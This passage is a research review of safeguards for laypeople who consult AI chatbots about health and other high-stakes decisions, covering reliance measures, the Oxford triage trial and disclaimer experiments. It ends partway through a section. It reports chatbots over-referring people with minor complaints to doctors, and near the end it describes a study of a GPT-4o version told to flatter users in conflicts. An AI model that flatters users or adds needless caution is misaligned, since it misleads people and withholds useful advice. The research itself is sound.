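# Safeguards for laypeople who use AI in high-stakes decisions: disclaimers, fixed options, forced reflection and handover to humans

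## What are the safeguards, and how can one tell whether they work?

Laypeople, who lack the training to judge whether advice is right, now ask AI systems what to do about chest pain, an eviction notice or a pension. Most of them use a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text in reply to text. A safeguard is any feature of the interface, the procedure or the rules meant to stop wrong or misread advice from leading to a wrong action. The main kinds are disclaimers, fixed answer options, systems that ask the user questions, designs that make people think first, statements of doubt, and handover to a human. Researchers have tested these safeguards on laypeople, and most of the evidence is medical.

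### From the question to the action

Suppose someone gets a severe headache that comes on within seconds. Most headaches pass, but one this sudden and severe can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency care. The person opens a chatbot, types that they have a terrible headache and asks what to take.

That message already leaves out the most important fact, how fast the pain came on. The model may reply with a question about this, or it may answer the message as typed and suggest a painkiller. Either reply may appear above a line of advice to see a doctor. The person compares the reply with their own hunch (a migraine, too many hours at a screen), then lies down, rings a family doctor, goes to an emergency department or calls an ambulance.

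In medicine, triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and where. The chosen course of action is called the disposition. Under-triage means choosing a less urgent disposition than the case needs, and over-triage means choosing a more urgent one. Mistakes can occur at any step leading to the disposition, so people can still make the wrong decision when using a model that answers well when tested alone, as a trial at the University of Oxford found. Each family of safeguards acts at a particular step.

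| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguards that act at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The person describes the problem | The message omits the sudden onset | The system asks the questions and follows a set protocol |
| The model produces an answer | It suggests a painkiller for a possible bleed | Instructions to the model; forced choice, a format that allows only one of a few listed options |
| The person reads the answer | They take a guess for a diagnosis | Disclaimers, stated doubt, explanations, sources |
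| The person weighs the answer | They accept or dismiss it without thinking | Cognitive forcing, a design that makes users reason for themselves before they can accept advice |
| The person acts | They wait until morning | Escalation, which passes the case to a human or an emergency service under a stated rule |

Other authors sort safeguards differently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, sort them by whether they change the model, the system around it or what the user knows. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, concentrate on explanations, expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing, and warn that these can backfire. Sorting by step makes it easier to see which problems a safeguard cannot fix. For example, a disclaimer under the reply cannot supply a detail the person never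 typed, and even a perfect set of questions does not get the person to a hospital.

The simplest safeguard at the answering step is an instruction to the model. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models on 171 medical-assistance questions, with instructions not to assume anything about the patient's state that they could not observe, to offer criteria or ask for clarification instead, and not to move on before the current step was complete. Errors became less common, but on average 47.5% of replies still contained at least one, and the best combination of model and context erred on 28.1% of the questions.

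### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. The person with the headache over-relies by going to bed with a bleed because the chatbot suggested a painkiller, and under-relies by dismissing a correct instruction to call an ambulance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance, the desired behaviour, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

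Over-reliance in this sense describes an outcome and can occur without carelessness. Passi and colleagues quote a thought experiment in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they do well to follow the AI, but the usual definition still counts this as over-reliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. A layperson who consults a very accurate model is in much the same position, and a safeguard that makes them more doubtful may do harm.

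Accepting advice also differs from being influenced by it. Someone who has already decided to go to hospital and then reads that they should go accepts correct advice, but it doesn't change their decision. Experimenters therefore often ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. But as Bo, Wan and Anderson point out in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, and many people at home will skip it and go straight to the chatbot. Such experiments may understate how much these people over-rely on the chatbot.

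### Why less over-reliance can mean worse decisions

A safeguard that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that when an AI played devil's advocate, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, whether the AI performed well or badly.

A short formula shows when such a trade pays. Take a task with two options, going to hospital now or staying at home, in which rejecting the advice means taking the other option. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of right advice that people accept and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

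accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *w*)

The first term counts correct advice that people accepted, and the second counts wrong advice that they rejected. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum in different notation. The figures in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Model's accuracy | Safeguard | *r* | *w* | Accuracy of the decisions |
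|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 0.95 | 0.80 | 85.5 + 2.0 = 87.5% |
| 90% | added | 0.90 | 0.60 | 81.0 + 4.0 = 85.0% |
| 60% | none | 0.95 | 0.80 | 57.0 + 8.0 = 65.0% |
| 60% | added | 0.90 | 0.60 | 54.0 + 16.0 = 70.0% |

The safeguard changes people's behaviour by the same amount with both models. It lowers accuracy with the better model because that model's advice is right nine times out of ten, so there is far more right advice for people to reject by mistake than wrong advice for them to catch.

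To find the break-even point, write Δ*r* for the fall in *r* and Δ*w* for the fall in *w*. The safeguard gains (1 − *a*)·Δ*w* and loses *a*·Δ*r*. Accuracy therefore rises only if

Δ*r* / Δ*w* < (1 − *a*) / *a*

With a model that is 90% accurate, the right-hand side is 1/9, so a safeguard breaks even if acceptance of right advice falls by one percentage point for every nine points that acceptance of wrong advice falls. With a 60% accurate model, it is 2/3. The safeguard in the table loses one point for every four, so it breaks even at a model accuracy of 80%. A safeguard that helped users of an older model can therefore harm them when a more accurate model replaces it.

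The decisions in the first row of the table are 87.5% accurate, and the group would have scored 90% by accepting all of the model's advice. Yet 8 of the 12.5 percentage points of error come from accepting wrong advice, which seems to call for more scepticism. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace the same contradiction in published experiments to a definition that mixes two failings. People may follow advice too often or too seldom overall, or they may follow it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. A general warning mostly affects how often people follow advice.

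Schoeffer and colleagues show how much final accuracy depends on which advice a person follows. If a model is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, the final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. They also show that anyone who accepts a share of the advice smaller than 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the model's accuracy, will do worse than the model alone, however well they choose. For a model that is 90% accurate, that threshold is 80%.

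Bo and colleagues measured quantities close to *r* and *w*. Their 400 participants answered hard questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, before and after seeing advice that was right half the time. When the first answer differed from the advice, *r* was 0.66 and *w* was 0.56 without a safeguard. Highlighting the words to which the model gave low probability lowered *r* to 0.52 and *w* to 0.38. By the formula, highlighting improves the accuracy of final answers only if the model is right in fewer than about 56% of such disagreements. For replies that argued for an answer without stating it, the threshold was near 70%.

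Both figures overstate the benefit of the safeguards, because the questions had five options and a person who rejected wrong advice could still choose another wrong answer. The falls in *r* were also small enough to be due to chance. A plain disclaimer did better on these questions, cutting *w* to 0.44 without lowering *r*, but it did not similarly improve appropriate reliance on the study's other task.

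### When the errors are not equally harmful

The formula treats every error alike, which triage does not allow. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a study of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, notes that under-triage may delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly adds to the use of health services. Guo and colleagues build this into their framework by scoring errors by what they cost. In the formula, let *H*ₒ be the average harm when someone accepts wrong advice and *H*ᵤ the average harm when someone rejects right advice. The safeguard now reduces total harm if

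Δ*r* / Δ*w* < [(1 − *a*) / *a*] · (*H*ₒ / *H*ᵤ)

Whether medicine justifies more friction depends on which way the model errs. Suppose, again for illustration, that a needless trip to hospital does one unit of harm and a missed emergency does ten.

If the 90% model's mistakes are all missed emergencies, and people reject correct advice only when it tells them to stay at home, the harm ratio is 10. The safeguard in the table then cuts harm from 845 to 690 units per 1,000 people, even though it leads to more wrong decisions. If the model's mistakes are all needless referrals, and people reject correct advice only when it tells them to call an ambulance, the ratio is 1/10 and the same safeguard raises harm from 530 to 960 units. Real services fall between these extremes. Anyone adding friction to a triage chatbot needs to know the mix of these errors, and may do better to slow people down only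 when the advice is to stay at home.

### Weight of advice

Some advice comes as a quantity, and people can follow it part of the way. Weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it in full). If a tenant thinks a landlord owes £400, reads a chatbot's estimate of £1,000 and then claims £700, the weight is 0.5. The measure doesn't include whether the advice was correct, so a weight of 1 is a good result only if the chatbot's estimate was right.

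The average weight people give to advice can also mislead. When Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, the weights clustered in two peaks, so an average could describe hardly anyone. Two studies can also report very different reliance from the same behaviour if they use different cut-offs. In the bean task, 79.7% of answers counted as reliance if any movement towards the advice was enough, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

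Measurement is even harder in conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot may argue for both options or influence a user gradually over many turns, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject.

### From stated trust to harm

Whether a safeguard appears to work also depends on what the researchers measured. The usual outcomes, from weakest to strongest evidence, are stated trust, choices in hypothetical scenarios, real decisions and harm.

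It is easy to ask people how much they trust an adviser, but their answers are a poor guide to their behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The rest decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either after a live chat with an AI or another person, or with no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers far more trustworthy than the human ones, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with none, and chance could explain these differences. The experiment cannot show whether participants relied on the advice appropriately, because a donation has no correct answer.

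Schoeffer and colleagues explain that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following advice, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow it. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether people have used advice well. On the LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues found that people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had handled it correctly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends looking at objective performance and at whether people recover from errors. Results on behavioural measures are mixed. Raees and Papangelis count seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases of no clear effect.

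A vignette is a short written case used in place of a real one. Researchers can decide in advance what level of care is right and give the same case to hundreds of people, which makes over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI easy to count. But participants are not in pain or frightened, face no consequences for a wrong choice, and read a description that already identifies the relevant symptoms. Success on vignettes is useful initial evidence that a safeguard works. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people would act the same way with their own symptoms.

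Some of the evidence comes from real decisions, although researchers often have to rely on what people say they did. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The same work found no improvement in their well-being, so evidence that people followed advice does not show that they benefited from it.

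Safeguards exist to prevent harm, but harm is the hardest outcome to study. In the headache example, researchers would have to find out whether people with a bleed reached treatment in time. This would mean following a great many participants for days, since few headaches are bleeds. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the known cases of harm from inaccurate LLM output are often isolated. They attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure over-reliance outside the laboratory, and argue that developers should not wait for more cases before acting.

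## Where is a model's accuracy lost when a layperson uses it?

The best evidence comes from the Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It asked 1,298 British adults to identify the problem in a written medical case and decide what to do about it, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers also scored the chatbots alone and kept the transcripts, so they could see how much accuracy was lost before the model answered and how much afterwards.

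### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten cases that people might face at home, from a common cold to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. They revised each case until they all agreed on the right disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their merged lists became the answer key. Every case also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

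The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person worked through up to two cases, and the researchers collected responses until each group had given 600, for a total of 2,400.

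For each case, participants chose one of five dispositions: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the conditions that had led them to that choice. This second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, no matter how many wrong ones it also included.

To test the models alone, the researchers gave each model the full text of every case and asked it the same two questions 60 times per case.

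### How much accuracy went missing, and when

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
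| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 29 percentage points lower when it talked to a person about the case than when it read the full case. Accuracy fell by more than 31 further points between the conversation and the person's final answer. So even a perfect description of the symptoms would have prevented only about half of the loss.

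Command R+ did worst of the three models when tested without users and best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions, between 0.34 and 0.43 per answer, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for users of GPT-4o. Those ranges overlap slightly, so the order of the models is uncertain. Still, a model's score without users, and even what it wrote in the chats, gave little indication of which model served its users best.

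People in the control group, who had no chatbot, were more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users named one, roughly 47% of the control group did. The control group also named more of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. One possible reason is that an NHS page lists the symptoms of a single condition, which readers can check against the case, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on what the user thought to type.

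For dispositions, however, most of the shortfall was there before any layperson became involved, because the models alone averaged only 56.3%. Someone who entered the whole case and followed the reply would still have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and the difference between chatbot users and the control group was not statistically significant. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham suggests that models make these errors because they are trained mostly on textbooks and case reports, and are exposed to far less of the open-ended judgement that doctors acquire in practice.

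Participants in every group also tended to choose less urgent care than was needed. Developers have a motive to make chatbots send everyone to a doctor, but Bean and colleagues found no clear sign in this trial that people using them sought more care. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, though the difference was too small to be reliable.

### What people left out

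To see what went wrong in the chats, the researchers read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and case. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. With so few chats, the true share of incomplete opening messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

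In one of these chats, a participant with the gallstones case told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The message did not mention where the pain was or how often it came, both of which pointed towards gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had those details on the screen but did not know that they mattered, and a layperson cannot be expected to know this.

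Two users of GPT-4o were given the same case, a bleed around the brain, and both typed that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care. It told the other that it might be a migraine or a tension headache and that rest in a dark room could help. Bean and colleagues treat the pair as a case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. Sudden onset does matter medically, so the user's omission played a part. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a warning sign even without it, and the model would have learned the rest by asking how the pain began.

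The models also made mistakes of their own. In two chats, the model's first reply was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In one chat, the model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which is useful to someone in Britain.

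The way people frame a problem can reduce accuracy as much as what they omit. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, and these narrowed what the model discussed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found the same weakness without lay participants, by varying the wording of its cases. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were almost 12 times as high when the case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (anything from 3.7 to 36.6 times fits the data), but people often make such remarks when they talk about being ill.

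Omissions also occur outside experiments. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed HealthChat-11K, a large collection of real health conversations with chatbots, and found that users may unintentionally leave out context, which can lead to misleading replies. It also found that users often ask for the same information repeatedly, especially when the problem is hard to identify.

### What people took from the replies

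Participants had to decide which parts of the model's answer to use. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants therefore saw about two wrong suggestions for every right one, often worded with the same confidence.

Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement was only slightly better than choosing at random.

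A few transcripts and comments hint at how people chose. Two participants seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one said it had "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later, which was a clever check but left the model with less evidence. Some people noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and corrected it. In a kidney-stone case, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user still reached the right answer.

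Participants are responsible for only part of this loss. GPT-4o extracted the names of conditions from each chat, and the figure of 65.7% includes any chat in which a relevant condition appeared at all. A condition that the model mentioned in passing, near the end of a list of likelier causes, counted as much as one it recommended acting on. Some participants may therefore have followed the model's main advice and still chosen the wrong condition.

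The trial also cannot separate over-reliance from under-reliance, because participants did not give an answer before using the chatbot. Nobody can tell how many abandoned a correct initial idea or how many kept a wrong one despite good advice.

People did not seem to notice that the chatbot had failed to help. Users of GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although their dispositions were no better and they named fewer relevant conditions.

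### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the results

Developers usually test a medical chatbot on exam questions before releasing it. Bean and colleagues tested their models on 236 questions from MedQA, a standard set drawn from medical licensing exams, choosing questions about the conditions in their ten cases. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right.

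An exam question leaves out the steps where the trial found most of the trouble. The question writer has already selected the relevant symptoms and put them in medical terms, the possible answers are listed, and no layperson has to act on the result. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's unsorted account and a ready-written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites an old outpatient study in which doctors, after reading the referral letter and taking the history, had already reached the diagnosis they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new patients.

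Simulated patients test a model in conversation, but they did much better than the real participants. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, under instructions to describe the case in everyday language, invent nothing and keep its messages short. In 300 conversations with the three models, these simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

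The simulated patients were too accurate on average, and their results also failed to show which cases people would find difficult. For dispositions, a case that was ten points easier for simulated patients was only two to three points easier for people, whereas a perfect simulation would have matched the full ten. For conditions there was no relationship. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated patients got the disposition right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Real people given the same case ask different things, forget different details and draw different conclusions. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge also does not remove what it learned in training, so the simulated patients may well have interpreted the replies more expertly than a layperson could.

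Testing whether a safeguard works therefore requires trying it on people and scoring their final decisions. An instruction that makes the model ask more questions could raise the share of chats with a correct suggestion without changing what users decide. Warnings and forced reflection act on the reader, so a test without readers cannot measure their effect. Simulated patients are still useful for catching crude faults cheaply before a trial. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares testing of this kind to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

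A safeguard might do better than a plain chatbot and still leave people worse off than a search engine would, as the plain chatbots here did when people tried to name conditions. A useful trial would therefore compare people using the model with the safeguard, people using the same model without it and people using their usual sources.

Few studies come close to answering this question. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of chatbots for symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mostly on people's reports of their own use and opinions. Kopka and Feufel (2026) studied how to prompt ChatGPT for advice on seeking care but left the effect on users' decisions to future work.

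### How far the results carry over to real patients

The Oxford trial was large, and the researchers registered the part with human participants in advance. After starting a case, 101 participants dropped out, at similar rates in all four groups, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the results. The trial's main weaknesses are its age and its use of invented cases.

The data come from August to October 2024. According to The Star, OpenAI has since phased out the ChatGPT model used in the trial, and a spokesperson said its current models are significantly better at health questions. Searching without a chatbot, as the control group could, has also changed. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in 2024, but someone who searches for their symptoms today may read one before reaching the NHS website.

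As in any vignette study, the participants had nothing at stake, and they received £2.25 whatever they chose. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Someone who is really ill has more reason to describe the problem carefully and read the reply twice, but may also panic or look for reassurance. Unlike real patients, participants also couldn't answer questions that the case didn't cover, such as whether the pain moves when they press on it. This probably made the trial harder for a chatbot that asks good questions, but the ready-written symptoms made it easier.

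Real use also lasts longer. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients, found people returning to chatbots to prepare for appointments, understand medical terms, weigh what a doctor had told them and find comfort. Over such a period, a wrong first answer may get corrected, or a patient may come to trust the chatbot enough to stop checking. The study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show which is more common.

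### Have stronger models narrowed the gap?

Nobody knows yet. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests without users, and even there the picture for triage is mixed.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Many recommended more urgent care than was needed. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that only a few, GPT-5 among them, ever recommended self-care. According to Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints*, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong recommendations in 42% of cases when the researchers entered exactly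 the same text several times, an inconsistency that a user who asks only once cannot see.

In a structured test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, which is more dangerous than over-triaging them. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within a day or two. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the model and how much to the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 cases, and their average accuracy was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in another.

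Newer models may have made more progress with the missing details. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. If so, the share of conversations that contain a correct suggestion has probably risen, but that would not be enough by itself. With GPT-4o, people's final answers contained a relevant condition at most about 53% as often as the chats did (34.5 divided by 65.7). If a newer model named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and the same ratio held, about half of people would name one in their final answers, roughly the same share as in the 2024 control group, which had no chatbot. To do much better, the model would also have to give fewer wrong suggestions alongside the right one, or people would have to get better at telling them apart.

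A Chinese trial could show whether this has happened. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 adults. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then consulted either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to four models alone and to 33 experienced general physicians. The registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and none appear to have been published by early December 2026.

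Because participants answered before and after, this design can show how often the chatbot changed a wrong first answer to a right one and how often it did the reverse. The Oxford trial could not show this. Answering first may also have made people more careful than they would be at home. The researchers excluded anyone in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. They also excluded people who answered "don't know". If hasty DeepSeek users made worse decisions, excluding more of them would make the chatbot look better than it is, so the published results will need to show what happens with those people included.

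A newer trial by Google studied a different task, preparing for a medical appointment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned 802 American adults either to an AI agent that gathers the patient's history and helps them prepare or to a plain chatbot built on the same model. Clinicians who did not know which system they were rating preferred the agent's results, and so did the patients. The same model can evidently serve people better or worse depending on how the conversation runs. But both groups used AI and both were preparing to see a clinician, so the trial does not show whether either system would get someone with a dangerous headache to hospital.

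Researchers in Lahore are testing a remedy for the failures found in the Oxford trial. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial of 220 laypeople that began in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027. One group uses unmodified GPT-4o. The other uses a version that asks about the patient's history before it suggests anything, then lists the possible conditions with their approximate likelihood and a recommended level of care. Both groups may also search the web. Since both use GPT-4o, any difference will come from the questions and the layout of the answer, and the trial will not test stronger models.

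## Do disclaimers and warnings change what people do?

Disclaimers are meant to make readers more careful without changing the model or the conversation. In the experiments so far, general warnings have lowered trust in chatbots more reliably than they have changed decisions. Warnings that give instructions or identify risky questions look more promising, but researchers have mostly tested them by asking people what they intend to do.

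### How a warning should work

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" prevents harm only if the reader notices it, understands it, sees that it applies to their case and then acts differently. The person with the sudden headache, whose chatbot suggested a painkiller, would have to notice the small print, realise that this suggestion might be wrong and find a way to check it before acting on it.

Many people do not take in a warning. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports an experiment with 508 German adults, some of whom saw a notice that a chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The researchers later checked whether participants remembered receiving information about the sources, and 55% failed this check.

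Repetition probably makes this worse. The same disclaimer appears under a cake recipe and under advice on chest pain, and people learn to skip text that never changes (habituation). In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) caution, based on earlier research, that people get annoyed by frequent spoken warnings and start to ignore them, especially after false alarms. How quickly this happens with chatbot disclaimers is unknown, because experiments usually show the warning in a single session.

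Readers who notice the disclaimer may still misunderstand it. "Can make mistakes" does not specify how often mistakes happen or on which questions. Some people take the admission as a sign of honesty, as a few did in a small survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026). The placement of the disclaimer made no significant difference in that survey.

People also tend to think that a warning is meant for someone else. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked participants to comment on warnings about LLMs and health. One said they were not very concerned about the risks for themselves but worried about other users. Many others wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Working out how to verify it is especially hard for laypeople, who need to know where else to turn.

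### How common are disclaimers?

Whether disclaimers change what people do depends on what counts as a disclaimer. A strict disclaimer is a statement about the system, such as "I am not a doctor". A referral addresses the user's problem by telling them to see a professional. Strict disclaimers are now rare in many models' replies, while referrals are nearly universal.

In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked 17 LLMs 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, three times each (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They counted only strict disclaimers, which appeared in 26.3% of replies from models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

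The starting figure for that decline comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. The researchers also queried the models through the programming interface for developers, so their count leaves out the fixed disclaimer that ChatGPT and Gemini display in their apps. Someone using a 2025 model in an app may see a disclaimer beneath every conversation even though the model never writes one.

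Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of medical images for which models included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from that year, included disclaimers for 26.0% to 68.8% of images, depending on the image type.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a newer count that covers only mental health. It collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to 19 cases, each written in three versions, from the viewpoint of a clinician, a caregiver and the person affected. Overall, 11% of replies contained a strict disclaimer and 85% recommended seeing a professional. Without the clinician versions, the figures were 14% and 95%. The referral figures may be somewhat too high, because an LLM counted the referrals and found more than human coders did in a sample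 (85% against 74%).

Disclaimer rates varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in about 90%. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards almost never included one, but told at least 96% of caregivers and patients to see a professional. Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend from older to newer models. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in only 12% of its replies to people describing their own condition, far below the 80.7% that Sharma and colleagues had measured for mental-health questions. The way researchers phrase their questions can evidently affect disclaimer rates as much as a model's release date does.

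*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models in July 2025 on 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. A doctor and a psychologist rated each question's urgency. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised consulting a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. The advice was more insistent for more urgent questions, and all but 4 of the 160 replies to urgent questions explicitly recommended seeing someone.

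Yet about a third of the questions described problems that could wait or be treated at home, and three of the four models told most of these people to see a professional too. When nearly everyone gets this advice, it can't help someone with a headache decide whether theirs is dangerous. The useful part of the advice is how soon to go, but readers who have learned to skip the standard wording may miss it.

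### What happened when researchers added a general warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases that were deliberately ambiguous between two diagnoses and chose a diagnosis for each. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing that the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. With the warning displayed, 15.9% changed their diagnosis, compared with 15.3% without it.

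That is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students had medical training and already discounted the advice. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning cut the odds of switching by more than half or more than doubled them. Because the cases fitted both diagnoses, the trial could not show whether students were right to resist the advice. Laypeople who trust a chatbot more might react more strongly to the same warning.

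Greussing and colleagues had members of the public read a conversation in which a chatbot explained the use and possible health risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen. A notice about unknown data sources had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers, even among those who passed a memory check. People's general attitude towards chatbots was far more closely related to their ratings. But nobody had to make a decision, and everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement.

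*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no banner or a banner with one of three labels, which stayed above the chat throughout. Afterwards they rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise make amends.

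The table gives the difference between each label and no label, in standard deviations.

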